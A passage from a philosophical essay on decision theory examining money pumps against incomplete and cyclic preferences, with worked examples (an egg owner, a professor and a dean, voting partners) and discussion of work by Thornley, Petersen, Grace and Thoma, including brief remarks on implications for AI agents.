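The dealer can still take her dollar. He first offers her the album for the egg. She has no preference against the swap, so she may accept. He then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. She has no preference against that either. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with A⁻, the egg minus a dollar. Both assignments rank A⁻ below the egg she started with, so she is worse off by her own lights.

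Ruth Chang suggested this scheme, and Gustafsson discusses it as a money pump against gaps in preferences. It differs from the Upfront Money Pump because the owner of the egg could have refused either swap without choosing against a preference, whereas the professor could keep her money only by choosing against one.

An observer could easily mistake her for someone like the professor. Suppose he makes her choose between two options at a time, and she happens to take the album over the egg, the egg less a dollar over the album, and the egg over the egg less a dollar. Her choices form a circle, although only the last one reflects a preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) warns that such forced choices can make a fully rational agent look less than rational. The warning concerns the data that developers use to align AI systems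 with human values, which generally come from people who had to state a preference and could not call two alternatives incomparable.

It is also not irrational for the woman to stay undecided when a dollar changes hands. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, conclude that arguments from such small changes need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably do so only if the agent's preferences are complete. If the woman's preferences were complete, being undecided would mean she was indifferent between the album and the egg, and also between the album and the egg less a dollar, even though she prefers the egg to the egg less a dollar. That would violate the principle that indifference is transitive. If her preferences have gaps, she can be undecided in both comparisons without being indifferent, so she does not violate the principle.

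### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else be liable to pursue dominated strategies. He was responding to the many people who expected advanced AI to maximise expected utility because they thought such a theorem existed. Several of the theorems they cite, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems concern beliefs, and the complete class theorem starts from a measure of loss that an agent with gaps doesn't have. The remaining arguments are money pumps, which depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses.

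Thornley proposes a rule that undermines one of these assumptions. An agent that follows it never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. The woman may swap the egg for the album, but she has then turned down A, so she can't accept A⁻ and keeps the album. This doesn't leave her worse off by her own lights, because she doesn't prefer A⁻ to the album.

He also gives a short proof that the rule never makes such an agent act against a preference. Suppose the agent knows it can either keep A or give it up and then choose between B and C, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose also that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It would give up A only if at least one of B and C is no worse than A by its preferences. Suppose this is C, and the rule forbids B because the agent prefers A to B. The rule would then go against the agent's preferences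 only if the agent also preferred B to C. But then it would prefer A to C, which contradicts the assumption that C is no worse.

The proof doesn't cover the professor, whose preferences aren't transitive. When she holds B and the dean offers A⁻, Thornley's rule requires her to refuse even though she prefers A⁻, just as Thoma's rule did. Both rules also let past options affect what someone may do now, which Hedden would dislike. But Thornley's rule is easier to accept, because for agents with gaps in their preferences, it only settles choices that those preferences leave open.

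An agent that avoids sure losses can still miss a sure gain. John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, had earlier suggested that an agent with gaps should trade only for things it prefers to what it has. This rule protects the woman from the dealer because she never gives up the egg for the album. But suppose the dealer would then have offered her the egg and an extra dollar for the album, which scores 11 and 6. By refusing the first swap, she keeps only the egg and misses something that both assignments rank higher. Thornley also proposed a broader rule that compares whole series of trades. It excludes any series whose result is lower than another's on at least one assignment and higher on none, and lets the agent choose freely among the rest.

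Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that a rule of this kind works quite generally. He calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never willingly accepts one or passes up a sure gain. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent picks any currently acceptable plan that was not already worse than another such plan. The result holds even when chance affects what happens, provided that the agent uses backward induction. The agent may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. But if a chain of options, each liked at least as much as the next, includes a strict preference, it must not lead back to its start. The woman meets this condition, but the professor doesn't.

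Gustafsson still believes that rationality requires complete preferences and that a compelling money pump supports this. His argument adds a principle of precaution. As a commenter in an online discussion summarised it, an agent should avoid any situation where it could end up worse off but not better off, even if it would be free to avoid the worse result. On this principle, the woman should not take the album, because taking it makes A⁻ possible but nothing better than A. The commenter objected that she can take the album and keep it. That seems right if she can rely on herself to refuse the last offer. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, grant in a footnote that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

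### Will the gaps last?

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell focus more on whether agents with gaps will keep them than on whether such agents can avoid losses. They argue that these agents will tend to make commitments, or change themselves, in ways that complete their preferences. Wentworth had previously pictured an agent with gaps as a committee in which each member has a value assignment and can veto any trade. He and Lorell now argue that the members would do better to make contracts with one another.

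For example, suppose one of two trades will come up, each with a 50% chance. In the first trade, the first member would lose 1 point and the second would gain 5. The second trade would have the same effects with the members swapped. The members can agree in advance which trades to accept.

| Plan | Average change for the first member | Average change for the second member |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | 0 | 0 |
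| Accept only the first trade | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Accept only the second trade | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept either trade | 2 | 2 |

If each member has a veto, the committee refuses whichever trade comes up. But each member would gain 2 points on average from a contract to accept either trade. A committee bound by that contract acts as if it had a single value assignment, the sum of the two members' scores.

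Thornley answers that an agent using his broader rule doesn't need the contract. The agent compares whole plans and rules out refusing both trades, because accepting either one is better on both assignments. It may still choose any of the other three plans, so its preferences don't have to become complete.

Wentworth replied that agents often don't know which trades will come up, and that small examples leave out most of the trades an agent would meet in a larger world. Thornley thinks the agent can treat unknown offers as gambles and choose among plans as before. If it is too short-sighted to consider them at all, it ends up with less than it might have had, like someone who didn't buy a lottery ticket that would have won. But it doesn't know this, so the missed gain gives it no reason to change its preferences.

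A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* raised a different problem: an agent following Petersen's rule may just complete its preferences at the start. In the example, each of the three remaining plans is best under some weighting of the two assignments. Accepting only the first trade, for instance, is best if the second assignment has more than five times the weight of the first. Once the agent settles on a plan, it behaves like an agent with complete preferences.

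Petersen distinguishes what an agent may choose from what it actually chooses. If a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare hay with water, it may set off towards either. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't infer that it preferred the hay all along. Petersen also considers agents that meet options they had never thought of. He proves that, in cases without chance events, their choices never come to look complete over every set of options, and that no gaps close unless new options appear.

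This dispute matters a good deal to people who want AI systems to keep their gaps, such as Thornley, who hopes to use gaps to build systems that don't resist being shut down. It matters less to whether an agent with gaps does worse by its own lights. Wentworth and Lorell's prediction relies on the unanimity standard, since the contract is attractive only because both members do better under it.

### When the options are gambles

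So far, the unanimity standard has agreed with a simple comparison of what the agent got and what it could have had, but the two can disagree about gambles. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) describes a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She has a preference gap between keeping what she has and trading two oranges for four apples, and another between keeping what she has and trading two apples for four oranges. Someone then offers to toss a coin to decide which of the two trades she makes. The weights below are invented, and the numbers now measure how much better one outcome is than another, so that we can average them.

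| Option | Apples worth 1, oranges 3 | Apples worth 3, oranges 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep what she has | 0 | 0 |
| Gain 4 apples, lose 2 oranges | −2 | 10 |
| Gain 4 oranges, lose 2 apples | 10 | −2 |
| Toss a coin between the two trades | 4 | 4 |

Both assignments rank the coin toss above keeping what she has, so by the unanimity standard she does worse if she turns it down. But she prefers neither result of the toss to what she has. Her preference for the toss therefore violates a principle that Lederman calls Negative Dominance, under which an agent prefers one gamble to another only if she prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

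Lederman proves that this conflict is hard to avoid. Suppose an agent has gaps in both directions, as the consumer does, and values gambles over a single fruit at their average. Negative Dominance is then inconsistent with Independence, a standard condition that mixing two gambles with the same chance of a third does not change which is preferred. Lederman prefers to give up Independence. He proves that Negative Dominance is consistent with a fairly strong theory that still favours a gamble offering the same chances of better outcomes.

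Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use Negative Dominance to argue against any gaps in value. Suppose that the lives of an artist and a banker are incomparable, and that a coin will decide the careers of two people. In the first lottery, the coin decides which person becomes an artist and which becomes a banker. In the second, both become artists with slightly better lives on heads, and both become bankers on tails. The second lottery gives each person a better prospect, so it seems better overall. But each of its outcomes is incomparable with each outcome of the first, so Negative Dominance implies that it isn't better. Tarsney and colleagues prove that, with modest further assumptions, no ranking that allows incomparable lives can satisfy both Negative Dominance and the principle that a lottery is better overall if it gives each person a better prospect.

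They think that a defender of incomparability would most naturally reject Negative Dominance, and they suggest replacing it with a weaker principle. One lottery may be better than another only if, on every acceptable way of filling the gaps, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. These outcomes can differ from one way of filling the gaps to another. The consumer's coin toss meets this condition because one way ranks the extra oranges above what she has and the other ranks the extra apples above it.

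Francis and Gustafsson also reject Negative Dominance. In their example, someone chooses between a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days of vacation, and a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days. If she values money and vacation days linearly, she would presumably take the fixed package, even if she didn't prefer it to either possible outcome of the toss. They argue that Negative Dominance requires her to care about how the packages rank overall, beyond the pay and vacation the ranking is based on. This fits Thoma's view that preferences are only summaries of such considerations.

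Whether she loses can also depend on when we judge her choice. Suppose the owner of the egg can choose a gamble that gives her the egg on heads and the album on tails, or one that gives her the album on heads and the egg on tails, plus a dollar either way. If a dollar is worth a point, both assignments give the first gamble an average of 7.5 and the second 8.5. But once the coin has landed, she doesn't prefer what the second would have given her to what the first gave her. If it landed heads, for instance, she is undecided between the egg she has and the album and dollar she could have had. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (2013), Bales, Cohen and Handfield defend a principle on which she need not prefer the second gamble. Francis and Gustafsson argue that she must, because it gives her the same chances of getting something better. By the unanimity standard, taking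 the first gamble is a loss before the toss but not afterwards. The standard doesn't specify when to judge her choice, but it seems fairer to judge it by what she knew when she made it.

### Three partners and four offices

A group can have several value assignments in a more literal sense, because each member has one. Suppose three partners in a firm are choosing among four offices and rank them as follows.

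| Partner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | W | Z | Y |
| 2 | Y | X | W | Z |
| 3 | W | Z | Y | X |

The firm is now in W. Partners 1 and 2 outvote partner 3 and move the firm to X. Partners 2 and 3 then vote to move from X to Y, and partners 1 and 3 vote to move from Y to Z. A majority supports each move, but all three partners prefer W to Z.

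By the unanimity standard, the firm has done worse. Someone might object that only the partners have values, so only they have done worse by their own lights. But if the firm has any values, they presumably come from the partners, and it would be hard to defend an account of those values that ignored the one comparison on which all three agree.

Looking ahead would prevent this series of moves. The partners would see that moving to Y leads to Z, which partners 1 and 2 like less than X, so the firm would stop at X. But a landlord could still use the Upfront Money Pump. He first offers to move the firm from W to Z, then to Y if it refuses, and to X if it refuses again. A majority would take X over W at the last vote, so a majority would take Y at the second vote to avoid X, and another majority would take Z at the first vote to avoid Y.

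The circle comes from majority voting, not from any partner's ranking. If each partner had a veto instead, the firm would prefer W to Z and have gaps between all the other pairs. It would then be in the same position as the owner of the egg.

### Can one person be a committee?

Unanimity cannot produce a circle, because if every assignment ranks A above B and B above C, every assignment also ranks A above C. So no set of value assignments can represent the professor the way two represent the owner of the egg. Some people may have both gaps and circles. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds departures from completeness and transitivity (the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) together in its data on choice under uncertainty. It notes that economists have mostly built models that allow only one of these departures. A model could coherently allow both, but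 nobody has yet tested one against data.

However, majority voting can represent the professor's preferences. The majority preferences over the four offices form the same pattern as hers, with W corresponding to A, Z to A⁻, Y to B and X to C. We could therefore think of her as three inner voters who decide each comparison by majority. All three rank A above A⁻, so by the unanimity standard she would have lost something by paying the dean.

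But other sets of voters would fit her preferences just as well. McGarvey's theorem, from 1953, shows that any pattern of wins between pairs of options can arise from majority voting among some set of voters with consistent rankings. To make A beat B, we add two voters. One ranks A first, B second, and the remaining options in any order. The other ranks the remaining options first, in the opposite order, then A, then B. Both prefer A to B, but they disagree about every other pair, so they add two votes for A over B and change nothing else. We then repeat this for each other pair.

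The professor's four options form six pairs, so this method gives her twelve voters. The two we added for the pair A and A⁻ both favour A, and the other ten split evenly, so A beats A⁻ by seven votes to five. The twelve voters produce the same preferences as the three, but they are not unanimous about A and A⁻, so by the unanimity standard the professor has lost nothing.

Whichever voters we choose, only some options can count as losses. If all the voters rank one option above another, the first beats the second. It also beats everything the second beats, because each voter who ranks the second above some third option must rank the first above it too. The second option is therefore covered. A⁻ is the only covered option among the professor's four, so for any set of voters that fits her preferences, either A⁻ is the only loss or there is no loss, and her preferences don't determine which.

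We would need some evidence that the professor really has these three points of view before counting the three voters' verdict as her own, because the answer depends on which points of view she has. We didn't need to ask whether the two assignments were parts of the egg owner's mind, since any set that fitted her preferences gave the same answer.

Her story suggests at most two points of view. A part of her that cared about rank first would order the options A, A⁻, B, C, and a part that cared only about money would order them C, B, A, A⁻. These two parts disagree about every pair among A, B and C, so their votes on those contracts cancel out, and any other parts would have to produce the whole circle by themselves. It is hard to say what those other parts would care about. One of the three partners' rankings, translated into contracts, puts the assistant professorship first, the full professorship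 second and the associate professorship last, which fits neither a love of rank nor a love of money. The two parts we can make sense of both prefer A to A⁻ because she cares about money, which we can see without supposing an inner vote.

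## Would becoming consistent be an improvement by the agent's own lights?

The professor loses something when she pays the dean for a contract she could have kept, but that loss may or may not give her a reason to change her preferences. If thieves rob someone on a mountain road, she loses her wallet, but it doesn't follow that she should stop liking mountains. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz likewise splits the usual view of cyclic preferences into two claims, only one of which is that they make an agent exploitable.

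John Cantwell argued in 2003 that your preferences are incoherent if there are situations in which you can see that following them is bad for you. The Upfront Money Pump seems to be such a situation, because the professor can see from the start that following her preferences will leave her with A⁻ instead of A.

### What should she prefer instead?

Williamson replies that adopting consistent preferences would also lead the professor to do something she can already see is bad for her. Suppose she adopts the ranking A, B, C, and someone then offers her a simple choice between A and C, with no fees and no further offers. Under her new ranking, she would have to take A. But at present she prefers C to A, so she now thinks that taking A would be a mistake.

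Choosing a different ranking doesn't help. As with the coffee drinker, no consistent ranking fits all three of her present preferences, so following any such ranking would lead her to make some simple choice that she now thinks is a mistake.

Ties don't help either. If A and C were tied, she would be free to take A over C, which she now thinks is a mistake. Being indifferent between all three contracts would remove the circle, but it would permit three such mistakes: taking B over A, C over B, and A over C.

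Williamson illustrates the point with someone who prefers Bach to Dylan but might be able to train herself to prefer Dylan. She would then play Dylan when she could have played Bach, which is a worse choice by her present taste.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the money pump alone gives the professor a reason to reform. But any change in a strict preference fails the same test, even when the agent is consistent before and after it. If we look only at simple choices, the agent's existing preferences are always the best ones to have. But the professor may also meet the dean, and then some alternative preferences do better by her present ones. The table shows what happens in the Upfront Money Pump if she gives up one of her three preferences beforehand. If she gives up none, she ends with A⁻.

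| Preference she reverses | New ranking | What she gets from the dean | Does she now prefer it to A⁻? | Simple choice she now thinks a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to A | A, B, C | A | Yes | A over C |
| A to B | B, C, A | B | No | B over A |
| B to C | C, A, B | C | Yes | C over B |

So if she expected to meet only the dean, her current preferences would give her a reason to adopt the first ranking or the last. The middle ranking would leave her with B, which she now pays $20 to avoid. (By the covering measure, all three rankings are improvements, since A⁻ is covered and the three contracts are not.) If she expected only simple choices, she would have no reason to change.

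Most people will face simple choices far more often than they meet deans. Suppose she would now pay up to $300 to have C instead of A. If she reverses that preference and then has to choose between the two, she will take A and miss out on the option she would now pay $300 to have. In return, she is protected from a dean who charges her $20 each time they meet. On this rough estimate, she would have to meet the dean fifteen times for that protection to make up for one such choice. If the dean charged more, fewer meetings would be enough, but whether reform is worth it would still depend on which situations she is likely to face.

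### The contented professor

Someone might object that the reformed professor wouldn't mind. She now ranks A above B and B above C, so she is happy to take A over C. Her old preferences led her to a result that was bad by those same preferences, whereas her new choices are bad only by preferences she no longer has.

Williamson answers that an agent should not judge by the lights of someone she might become. This seems right, because if future contentment were a reason to change, it would be as good a reason to stop caring as to become consistent. A professor who stopped caring about money would be content to pay the dean $60, and one who became indifferent between all three contracts would be content with whichever she got.

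The objection does show, though, that acting on circular preferences in the Upfront Money Pump leads to a bad result by the standard of those same preferences, while acting on consistent preferences does not. So Cantwell may be right to call the professor's preferences incoherent, even if the professor has no reason, by her present lights, to adopt any particular replacement.

The case for revision is easier to make with inconsistent beliefs than with inconsistent preferences. Suppose someone believes that the faculty meeting is on Tuesday, that Tuesday is the 5th, and that the meeting is on the 6th. She can't become consistent without giving up something she now believes, but she can tell that at least one of the three beliefs is false, so she has a reason to check the calendar. The professor would have a similar reason to re-examine her three preferences if preferences could be mistaken,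 but their inconsistency alone doesn't show whether they can be.

### Expensive tastes

Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, develops a theory of choice for people with limited time and skill. He takes their preferences as given and asks only that they be consistent. Yet Williamson quotes his response to the money pump, which compares the costs of cyclic preferences with those of expensive tastes. Someone who enjoys only fine wine spends more than someone who is happy with table wine, and this may make her taste inconvenient, but not irrational.

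The comparison fits simple choices well. A drinker who buys a $100 bottle instead of a $10 one presumably thinks the better wine is worth the extra $90. If she trained herself to like the cheap one, she would save $90 but drink the worse wine, which she now considers a bad trade. Her present preferences therefore give her no reason to change, unless what she really wants is enjoyment and the cheap bottle would then give her just as much.

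It fits the dean example less well. The drinker gets something for her $90, while the professor pays $20 and has the contract she began with. She can say that the payment saved her from ending up with B, but only her own later choices would have led her there. A professor who ranked A over B and B over C would have kept both A and the $20, and the present professor prefers that result to her own. The drinker doesn't similarly prefer the results of people with cheaper tastes.

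### A tax on deciding piece by piece

Isaac Levi, whom Rabinowicz (2014) quotes at length in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, described the payments as a tax. Levi held that an agent at the first offer can't choose to refuse the whole series, since she can only predict what she will do later. She therefore never picks an option worse than another open to her at the time, he argued. He compared an agent who changes her preferences to avoid the tax to the fox who decides that the grapes are sour because he can't reach them, and asked, "Why should we mandate sour grapes?" Levi did think cyclic preferences were irrational, but his reason was that they leave an agent unable to choose properly when all the options are offered together.

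Rabinowicz takes a position in between. He calls an agent disunified if she decides on each offer separately, even if she foresees the later ones, and unified if she makes a single choice about the whole series. A unified professor would compare refusing every offer with paying and see that she gets the same contract either way, but has $20 more if she refuses. She might still have trouble choosing among A, B and C, but she would not choose A⁻, so she could avoid losing money without giving up her circular preferences.

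On this view, a money pump supports having consistent preferences only if you are going to make your decisions one at a time. It is easy to avoid deciding that way when the offers all come at once. Someone looking at both of the bookmaker's rain tickets can see that she would be paying $1.20 for $1, and she would have to deliberately ignore each ticket while judging the other. It is much harder when the offers come over months or years, because planning all the decisions together is laborious and a person may not have the self-control to follow the plan for that long. Rabinowicz therefore thinks that money pumps give a stronger reason for consistency than the more famous argument from bets offered all together.

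Levi later objected that deciding piece by piece is irrational when one could decide on the whole, because it ignores some of the available options. The fault would then lie in the professor's way of deciding, not in her preferences. Rabinowicz replies that everyone ignores some options, since there is always a more detailed plan one could have considered. He suggests the weaker requirement that someone who considers a dominated action should also consider at least one available action that dominates it. An agent who decides on each of three swaps separately doesn't violate this requirement. Refusing all three swaps dominates accepting all three, but she never considers accepting all three as a single option.

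This defence works for the series of swaps that Rabinowicz discusses, but not obviously for the Upfront Money Pump, which he and Gustafsson published later. There, the professor gets A⁻ and ends the series with a single action, paying the $20. If she can commit to refusing every offer, that plan dominates paying, and by Rabinowicz's own rule she ought to consider it. If she can't, she breaks no rule, but then Levi's first point applies and she could never have kept A. Either way, we can explain her payment without concluding that she should have different preferences.

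Rabinowicz agrees with Levi that avoiding the tax no matter what would be unreasonable. With consistent preferences, the professor would not have to plan everything in advance, but she would make some simple choices that she now thinks are mistakes. Which matters more to her depends on how good she is at planning and how often she has to choose between contracts.

### Why more consistent and not less?

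Katja Grace asks why an inconsistent agent should become more consistent instead of less. She argues that such an agent implicitly values everything equally, so it could call a change in either direction an improvement. That argument relies on chains of indifference the agent need not accept, but her question needs an answer even without it. If every change in the professor's preferences looks like a mistake in some simple choice, why should changes towards consistency be treated differently?

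The example of the dean partly answers this question. By becoming more consistent, the professor can keep A without paying for it, which she already wants. Becoming less consistent would give her new ways to lose money and, unless somebody paid her to be inconsistent, nothing in return. This comparison gives her a reason to prefer becoming more consistent to becoming less consistent, but not a reason to change at all, since she could also stay as she is.

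Some inconsistent agents have no reason to stay as they are. Grace's essay for AI Impacts has an example, although she uses it to make a different point. A creature is indifferent to trading a red ball for any number of blue balls between ten and fifteen. If it buys a red ball for fifteen blue balls and sells it for ten, it loses five blue balls each round. Grace expects that if the creature becomes consistent, it will settle on a rate of about twelve rather than develop a passion for something unrelated.

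Williamson's proof doesn't apply to this creature. After the reform, it refuses to trade fourteen blue balls for a red one. It was indifferent to that trade before, so the reform doesn't make it do anything it used to consider a mistake. It also stops losing blue balls, which it always wanted to keep. By its original preferences, the reform has a benefit and no drawback.

The same is true whenever an agent's strict preferences don't form a circle and there are finitely many options. We can build a ranking that respects all of these preferences by putting first an option to which the agent prefers no other, then repeating this with the remaining options until none are left. Such an option always exists. If the agent preferred another remaining option to each one, we could keep moving to a preferred option, and because there are finitely many, we would eventually return to an earlier one, so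 the preferences would form a circle.

The woman with the Fabergé egg could do this too, by ranking the album above or below the egg, without reversing any preference she has. She doesn't have to, since she can also avoid losses by remembering what she has turned down. But if she did, she wouldn't have to make any choice that she now thinks is wrong. Only agents whose strict preferences run in a circle, like the professor, have to give up a preference to become consistent.

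### Does inconsistency push towards its own repair?

Grace's main claim in the AI Impacts essay is that an agent's internal preferences can put it under real pressure to become coherent, however sensible its behaviour looks from outside. She lists three ways this pressure could operate: the agent may have an incentive to reform itself, its makers may have an incentive to reform it, or coherent agents may outcompete it. The last two don't depend on whether the agent would regard the change as an improvement.

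To illustrate the first, she describes an Assistant-Bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes or use the gym before evening. An observer could suppose that the bot wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wants the user to have a membership, preferably a better one, and more money, and it weighs these aims differently from one comparison to the next, its policy gives away money for nothing. The bot prefers money to nothing, so Grace concludes that it has a reason to change the policy, and that the natural way is to make its preferences more coherent.

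The first conclusion seems right. The final deal is worse than the first in every way the bot cares about, so the bot has a reason to avoid it. The second conclusion doesn't follow so easily. If the bot prefers the upgrade to the basic membership, the discounted deal to the upgrade, and the basic membership to the discounted deal, its preferences form a circle like the professor's, and any consistent ranking would go against at least one of them. The bot could instead keep all three preferences and compare the last deal with the first before signing, which is close to what Rabinowicz means by unified decision-making.

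Grace also compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the driveway. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and each partner blocks the other's plan. The cars behave identically, but we expect the second to drive off eventually. This is a good reason to look beyond behaviour, but it gives the second couple a reason to settle their conflict only if each partner would prefer some compromise, such as tossing a coin, to spending the day in the driveway. The professor has no such compromise among her three contracts. She does have one in her dealings with the dean, because every round costs her money and changes nothing else.

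In a footnote, Grace doubts that an incoherent creature "should necessarily want to reform, by its own lights", and says that she is assuming it for the essay. She also notes that pressure toward coherence hasn't made people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. In the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices between lotteries, many people still give answers that no assignment of expected utilities fits. Elsewhere, she says her impression is that people do become more coherent over time, but even if they do, that could reflect human habits rather than what inconsistent agents have reason to do.

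### Working at cross purposes

The commenter who described the plates suggested that the reason might come from a preference people naturally have for reducing conflicts among their other preferences. When they notice that one preference is undermining another, they stop, and all their preferences are better satisfied. Each success reinforces the habit, so they get better at spotting conflicts, much as traders who look for mismatched prices gradually make a market more consistent.

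If this standing wish for consistency is just one more preference, it can't support the argument Grace was looking for, which would apply even to alien minds. An alien mind might lack the wish, or might have it but care more about each preference in its circle. Even in a person, the wish would only add one more conflicting preference, and the person would still have to decide which to give up.

But much of the wish for consistency doesn't have to be an extra preference. The professor's preference for A over A⁻ already gives her a reason to avoid the dean's scheme, even if she doesn't care about consistency in general. The same goes for an alien mind that cares about anything it could lose through a cycle of choices. The commenter's habit is a way of acting on such reasons, and it would be useful to an agent that can notice these losses.

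The agent has reason to stop the waste, and that may not require new preferences. If the professor refuses to go round the circle, she ends up with the same contract and more money than if she had gone round, so none of her preferences is less well satisfied. If she instead gives up her preference for C over A, that preference is less well satisfied in every later choice between the two. The commenter's claim that all her preferences are better satisfied is therefore true of refusing the dean's scheme, but not of removing the circle from her preferences.

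Someone who wants consistency for its own sake might be embarrassed to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and would accept A when she could have had C to end the embarrassment. For her, becoming consistent could be an improvement even if no one ever exploited her preferences. A commenter under Grace's essay seemed to feel the opposite, writing that coherence has drawbacks and that being an efficient agent is worthwhile only in adversity. A wish for more consistency than is needed to avoid losses does seem to be something an agent merely happens to have.

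## Can an agent's own lights lie deeper than its preferences?

Most of the case against the professor has rested on her preference for A over A⁻, but an agent may lack even that preference. Suppose the professor compares two long contracts that differ only in a $20 fee. She reads about the fee, loses track of it while thinking about the pension, and comes to prefer the contract that includes it. If she signs that contract, she meets the pairwise standard, because she got the one she prefers. But she still cares about money just as much, and she gets nothing in return for the fee.

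Thoma would say that she has done worse by her own lights, because her preference is a faulty summary of what she cares about. If preferences can be faulty in this way, the critics' objection is weaker, because an agent with circular preferences may still care about features of her options, such as their pay, and we can use those to measure what she lost.

### How a preference can be mistaken

One of Thoma's three reasons for this view is that, as we saw, preferences usually come near the end of deliberation. The self-torturer's wish for less pain, which we might call a preference in everyday speech, is an attitude to one feature of his options. He can only choose between packages of pain and money, so he has to combine his attitudes into a verdict on each package, and he can combine them badly. Thoma adds that a preference explains very little by itself. If we ask why a colleague took one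 job over another and hear that she preferred it, we still want to know why she preferred it.

This shows that people can get their preferences wrong, though perhaps less often than it seems. If the professor has never settled how much rank matters to her compared with pay, her preference between A and C can't misrepresent her view on that, because she doesn't have one. The fee is a simpler case because it counts against one contract and nothing counts against the other, so she doesn't have to weigh anything.

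Another reason concerns principles such as Andreou's P, which forbids ending up with an option that differs from an available one only by a disadvantage. Most people find this hard to deny, at least for a single choice. But if rationality were only a matter of satisfying preferences, a professor who preferred A⁻ to A would have to take A⁻ and break the principle. Thoma concludes that the principle must rest on something other than preferences between options, most obviously attitudes to the options' features.

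A defender of preferences could reply that anyone who knowingly prefers A⁻ must see some advantage in it. Perhaps the professor expects to value the post more if she has paid for it. In that case, A⁻ has something in its favour and the principle doesn't apply. Thoma can accept this, since her claim covers only unambiguous losses. We can often tell the two cases apart by reminding the professor of the fee. If she lost track of it, she will probably change her mind, but if she wanted to pay, she won't.

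Thoma's remaining reason, which she calls weak, is that many economists already work this way. When someone's choices are inconsistent, these economists treat some of the choices as mistakes by that person's own lights, so they must take those lights to be something other than the person's actual preferences. But the practice is controversial, and Thoma has since criticised it herself.

### Cleaning up inconsistent preferences

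Economists have traditionally measured people's welfare by how well they satisfy their own preferences, which is straightforward only if those preferences are consistent. Behavioural welfare economics deals with people whose preferences are inconsistent, and its most common method is preference purification. The economist tries to work out what someone would have preferred if nothing had distorted her reasoning, and judges her welfare by those preferences. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", say that people often make choices they would have avoided with full attention, better information, more mental ability and more self-control.

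In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt that these improvements would always lead to one answer. They discuss an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler in which students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students, who were given the mug and could sell it back, valued it at a median of $7.12. Everyone would leave with either a mug or money, so it is hard to find a good reason for the difference. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

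Similarly, in a study by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. The time of the choice seems irrelevant to what they should eat next week, but knowing this doesn't help anyone decide between an apple and a Mars bar.

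According to Infante and colleagues, purification assumes that each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that stops it from acting on them. Economists take this inner agent's rationality for granted, without having described its psychology or shown that it exists. An economist could blame some distortion for the professor's preference for C over A, but he could equally well blame it for either of her other two preferences, and each diagnosis would give the inner agent a different ranking.

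Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are easier to identify. In some energy markets, suppliers offer the same product at different prices, and the tariffs are so complicated that households often fail to pick the cheapest. It may be reasonable to call this a mistake, since we can assume people would rather pay less for the same energy. They point out that prices give an objective ranking of the tariffs, whereas nothing similar ranks apples against Mars bars.

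A household on the more expensive tariff is much like the professor with A⁻, since it pays more for the same thing. The objective ranking by price is useful here because the household cares about price, but it wouldn't show that the hermit had done worse by his own lights. By contrast, a student who would take $5 instead of a mug, but would not sell her mug for $5, tends to keep whatever she has. Her two valuations conflict, but nobody can use them to take her money and give her nothing in return.

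Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, argues that purification can appeal to structural rationality, which requires a person's preferences to fit together, instead of assuming an inner rational agent. On this approach, the consistent preferences don't have to exist in her already.

In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) agrees that we can think of purified preferences as the ones a person ought to have. She also grants, for the sake of argument, that everyone ought to have consistent preferences. But she objects that there may be several ways to become consistent, none favoured by the person's attitudes. Economists commit the precision fallacy when they infer that, because someone ought to settle on a precise ranking, her interests are already precise enough to measure. They may also use their own values to choose a ranking for her. For example, advocates of nudging tend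 to assume that people really prefer the healthier snack.

### A rule that looks only at choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid these problems by relying only on choices. Under their rule, x is better for someone than y if she never chooses y when x is available. The rule covers choices from sets of any size, so it can rank some options even for the professor. The table gives her choice from every set of contracts that includes both A and A⁻.

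| Contracts on offer | What she chooses |
|---|---|
| A and A⁻ | A |
| A, A⁻ and B | A |
| A, A⁻ and C | C |
| A, A⁻, B and C | A |

In each of the first three sets, she prefers one contract to all the others, so we can assume she takes it. Her preferences don't determine the last choice, because for each of the four contracts there is another she prefers. We assume in the table that she takes A, but we could equally have assumed B or C. Since she never chooses A⁻ when A is available, the rule ranks A above A⁻. It doesn't rank A against C, because she takes C when only those two are available and A when all four are.

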